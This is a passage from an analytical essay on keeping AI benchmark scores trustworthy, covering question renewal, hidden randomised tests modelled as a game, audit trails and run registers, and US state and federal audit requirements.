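New questions make it harder to compare scores over time. If one model scores 70% on January's questions and another scores 74% on June's, the second model may be better or June's questions may be easier. The tester can run the first model on June's questions if its developer still offers it. Otherwise, the tester can keep some old questions in each new version to link its scores to the previous version's, but developers have had the most time to prepare for the old questions. Errors in the links also build up, so if each link adds an independent error of one point,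 twelve monthly updates add about 3.5 points.

Changing the weights does less damage to the record, as long as the tester has kept every model's result on each feature. Under the bank's original rule, a model with 60% on programming, 80% on factual questions and 90% on refusals scored 72. If the factual questions leaked, the bank could cut their weight from 0.3 to 0.1 and raise that of programming from 0.5 to 0.7. The model would then score 68, and the bank could recalculate all older scores the same way. As with Medicare's new formula, though, the change would also hurt anyone who earned a high result honestly.

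A tester can also retire a benchmark once it has leaked or the best models have nearly solved it. But retiring a benchmark can also favour a company. *The Benchmark Ceiling* warns that whoever runs a test can shape its results by deciding when to drop unfavourable items. Testers could limit this by announcing in advance when they will retire a test, for example once reviewers find faults in a tenth of its tasks.

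Replacement questions also cost money. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that useful questions become more expensive as models improve, because fewer people can write them. It cites pay data on more than 1,000 professionals who worked through micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. They earned more per hour there than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The data show that scarce expertise costs more, but not how the cost of a benchmark changes as models improve. Companies like micro1 also benefit if people accept the argument.

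The case for public funding doesn't depend on those data. Suppose new questions cost $1 million to write and are worth $3 million to buyers, researchers and regulators, but a private test owner can earn only $500,000 from them. The owner won't write them, even though they are worth more than they cost.

### Hidden and randomised tests

Hiding the questions stops developers from memorising them, but developers who know the topics can still neglect everything else. In *Strategic Evaluation: Incentivizing AI Capability Coverage with Private Benchmarks*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask how an evaluator could get developers to work on abilities the evaluator hasn't thought to test.

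They model this as a game. Society needs many kinds of task, some more than others. The evaluator knows about only some of them, and the developer may know about others. For example, the developer's staff may have noticed that their model gives poor medical advice in Swahili, which no public benchmark tests. The game has three steps:

1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score.
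2. The developer decides what to train its model for.
3. The evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score.

If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer trains for that list. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed list that leaves anything out can guarantee the best model for society. They propose drawing a single task at random from a secret list instead. The developer then trains for whatever it thinks might be on the list, so the evaluator benefits when the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows. For example, if the developer thinks Swahili medical questions might come up, it works on them even if the evaluator has never considered them.

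How well this works depends on the developer's beliefs. The evaluator's regret is the difference between the best possible model's value to society and the value of the model it gets. Truong and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 4*B* × TV(*μ*, *π*)

where *B* is the most that any task's result can vary between models, *μ* is how much each task matters to society, and *π* is how likely the developer thinks each task is to come up. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two in the probability they give to any group of tasks. Suppose real needs are 50% coding, 30% writing and 20% Swahili, but the developer expects 60%, 30% and 10%. The distance is 10%, so on a scale of 0 to 100 the regret is at most 40 points.

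The limit is loose, and the formula gives no guarantee once the distance reaches 25%. If the developer's beliefs match society's needs exactly, the regret is zero. But secrecy can't make a developer work on Swahili if the developer is sure the test covers only coding and mathematics.

A score from one random task would also be too noisy for a buyer to use. The evaluator can average *k* tasks, which reduces the variance of the score to about *σ*²/*k*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the model's results across tasks. But in the repeated version of the game, the developer sees the tasks after each round and learns what the evaluator tends to ask. After *t* rounds it has seen *kt* tasks, and the limit on regret becomes

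regret ≤ 4*B* × *kt* / (*kt* + *N*)

where *N* is the number of tasks that matter to society. The fraction measures how far the developer's beliefs have moved from a broad first guess towards the evaluator's actual habits. Suppose *N* is 1,000 and *σ* is 20 points. With 10 tasks a round, the score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the fraction reaches 33% after 50 rounds. With 100 tasks a round, the standard error is only about 2 points, but the fraction reaches 83%.

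The evaluator can counter this leakage by finding gaps in its test and filling them. It might learn of gaps from users' complaints, from incidents, or by checking which languages and skills the test covers. If it renews a share *ρ* of the test each round, what the developer has learned goes out of date. Truong and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for how many tasks to use:

*k* = *σρN* / (√(*ρN*) − *σ*)

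With 10,000 tasks, a renewal rate of 10% and a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, the rule gives about 10 tasks a round. The standard error is then nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale, too large to separate the leading models by their scores alone. The error in the gap between two models is smaller if both face the same tasks. The rule gives so few tasks because it simply adds the variance to the limit on misalignment. A leaderboard whose readers care about close contests would need more tasks and have to accept more leakage.

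Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the academic test MMLU. They used 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills and how much each question depends on them. The simulation had 400 tasks, but the evaluator knew of only 90. Those 90 all relied on the same four skills. A simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among the eight skills.

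When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer neglected the other four skills, however many tasks the evaluator used. With random secret tasks, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best result for society. A developer who knew about fewer skills did worse. Over 200 rounds without renewal, the developer's training drifted towards the evaluator's narrow list, and drifted faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With renewal, the loss peaked and then shrank. The worst combination was to reveal many tasks and rarely update them, which is how many public benchmarks work.

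The simulation tests the reasoning without real developers, and nobody has measured what developers believe about hidden tests. Renewal may also be slow in practice. Truong and colleagues note that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds a year. Their model also assumes that training for a task always makes an AI system better at it, so it covers neglected abilities but not memorised answers, which hidden questions counter more directly.

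### Audit trails and registers of test runs

An audit of an AI score can examine the test or the way the developer ran it. Ganhotra concentrates on the test, and proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score should publish with it:

- how people reviewed the tasks, and which ones they removed;
- any requirements that the automatic checks enforce but the task descriptions leave out;
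- what the testers did to prevent and detect leaks;
- how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

The second score would often be the most useful item for a buyer. Suppose reviewers find that 100 of 500 tasks are faulty or have leaked. A model solves 90 of those and 300 of the other 400, so it scores 78% overall but 75% on the sound tasks. A rival that scores 77% on both parts would rank below it overall but above it on the sound tasks. Outsiders could calculate this for the two SWE-bench tests if OpenAI published its verdicts on individual tasks.

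Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. In May 2026, for example, the coding-software company Cursor announced a model with scores on its own CursorBench, which outsiders can't check. An audit trail written by the company would be better than nothing, but outsiders would still have to trust it.

A register of test runs is needed to reveal that a developer tried 27 versions of a model and published only one, because an audit trail for the test wouldn't show this. Before each run, the developer would record the exact model version, harness, effort setting and number of attempts. The register would later show every result.

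A register is complete only if developers can't run the test without registering. Arena could keep a complete register because the votes come from its own website, and so could anyone who runs a hidden test. But developers can run a public benchmark on their own computers as often as they like, and outsiders wouldn't know about unregistered runs.

An auditor can also rerun part of a test. Suppose a developer reports 80%, and the auditor runs the same model on 100 randomly chosen tasks with the stated harness and gets 68%. The standard error is about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The developer may have used extra attempts or a different version of the model. But rerunning the same tasks can't detect memorisation, because a model that has memorised the answers will reproduce them. The auditor needs the training data or new tasks to detect it.

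Medicare audits deter gaming only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Audits of AI benchmark scores are far from meeting that condition. Leaderboard operators can remove a model, but by then the developer may already have used the score to win customers or raise money.

### What governments require

US lawmakers have begun to require audits of AI developers, though not of their benchmark scores. Illinois enacted the first such state law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, it broadly follows the laws of California and New York but adds the audit. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that the other two states only require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. It puts the maximum penalty in Illinois at $1 million for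 a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each company must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor may see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the company can forbid copying or require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

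The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. That section requires a company to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. The law doesn't require auditors to check scores on ordinary capability benchmarks, so a company could inflate its programming score without failing the audit.

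If a company uses a test of dangerous abilities in its risk assessment, the result belongs in the published summary, and the auditor can compare the summary with the company's records. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor could therefore ask whether a low score came from a weak harness or too few attempts, but the law doesn't require the auditor to rerun the test.

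The federal commitments come sooner but are less specific. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the White House announced deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are also to announce plans for controls that keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

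None of these commitments mentions evaluation scores. An auditor who monitors model safety might well look at safety tests, but the announced dates do not require it to. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

### Secret questions and public procedures

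Hiding test questions makes it harder for developers to game the scores, but it also shields testers from criticism. *The Benchmark Ceiling* proposes keeping the questions secret while they are in use and publishing the procedures. Outsiders would learn who runs the test, who wrote the questions and what qualifications they have, how the testers check for contamination, and when the testers last updated the test or retired questions.

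The argument rests on a simple model of how a benchmark ages:

next year's validity = (1 − depreciation) × this year's validity + renewal

*The Benchmark Ceiling* assumes that publishing live questions makes a test depreciate faster, because developers can prepare for them, and that publishing procedures increases renewal, because critics can press the testers to do better. It doesn't measure either effect. Suppose a test starts the year with a value of 100, loses 20% of it and gains 15 points through renewal, ending at 95. If publishing the questions doubles the loss to 40%, the test ends at 75.

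Publishing questions also lets outsiders find mistakes in them, a benefit the model leaves out. OpenAI was able to find the faults in SWE-bench Pro because another company had published the benchmark's tasks. FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, so outside mathematicians had little chance to notice the errors that Epoch AI later corrected. Publishing the authors' qualifications wouldn't have revealed a wrong answer key.

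Private tests may not stay useful longer than public ones. In Akhtar and colleagues' small sample, the two were about equally saturated. Running a private test on a commercial model still sends every question to the developer's servers.

Testers could get much of the benefit of both secrecy and publication by letting independent reviewers check live questions in confidence, then publishing the questions when they retire them. Illinois's rules for auditors, which combine full access with limits on copying and a ban on financial ties, offer a model for these reviewers. Outsiders could then recheck old scores and find faults, though only after buyers had relied on those scores. By the reasoning of Truong and colleagues, each published batch would also teach developers what kinds of questions the tester tends to ask. Testers who publish old questions therefore have to keep adding new kinds of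 task, not just new questions of the same kind.
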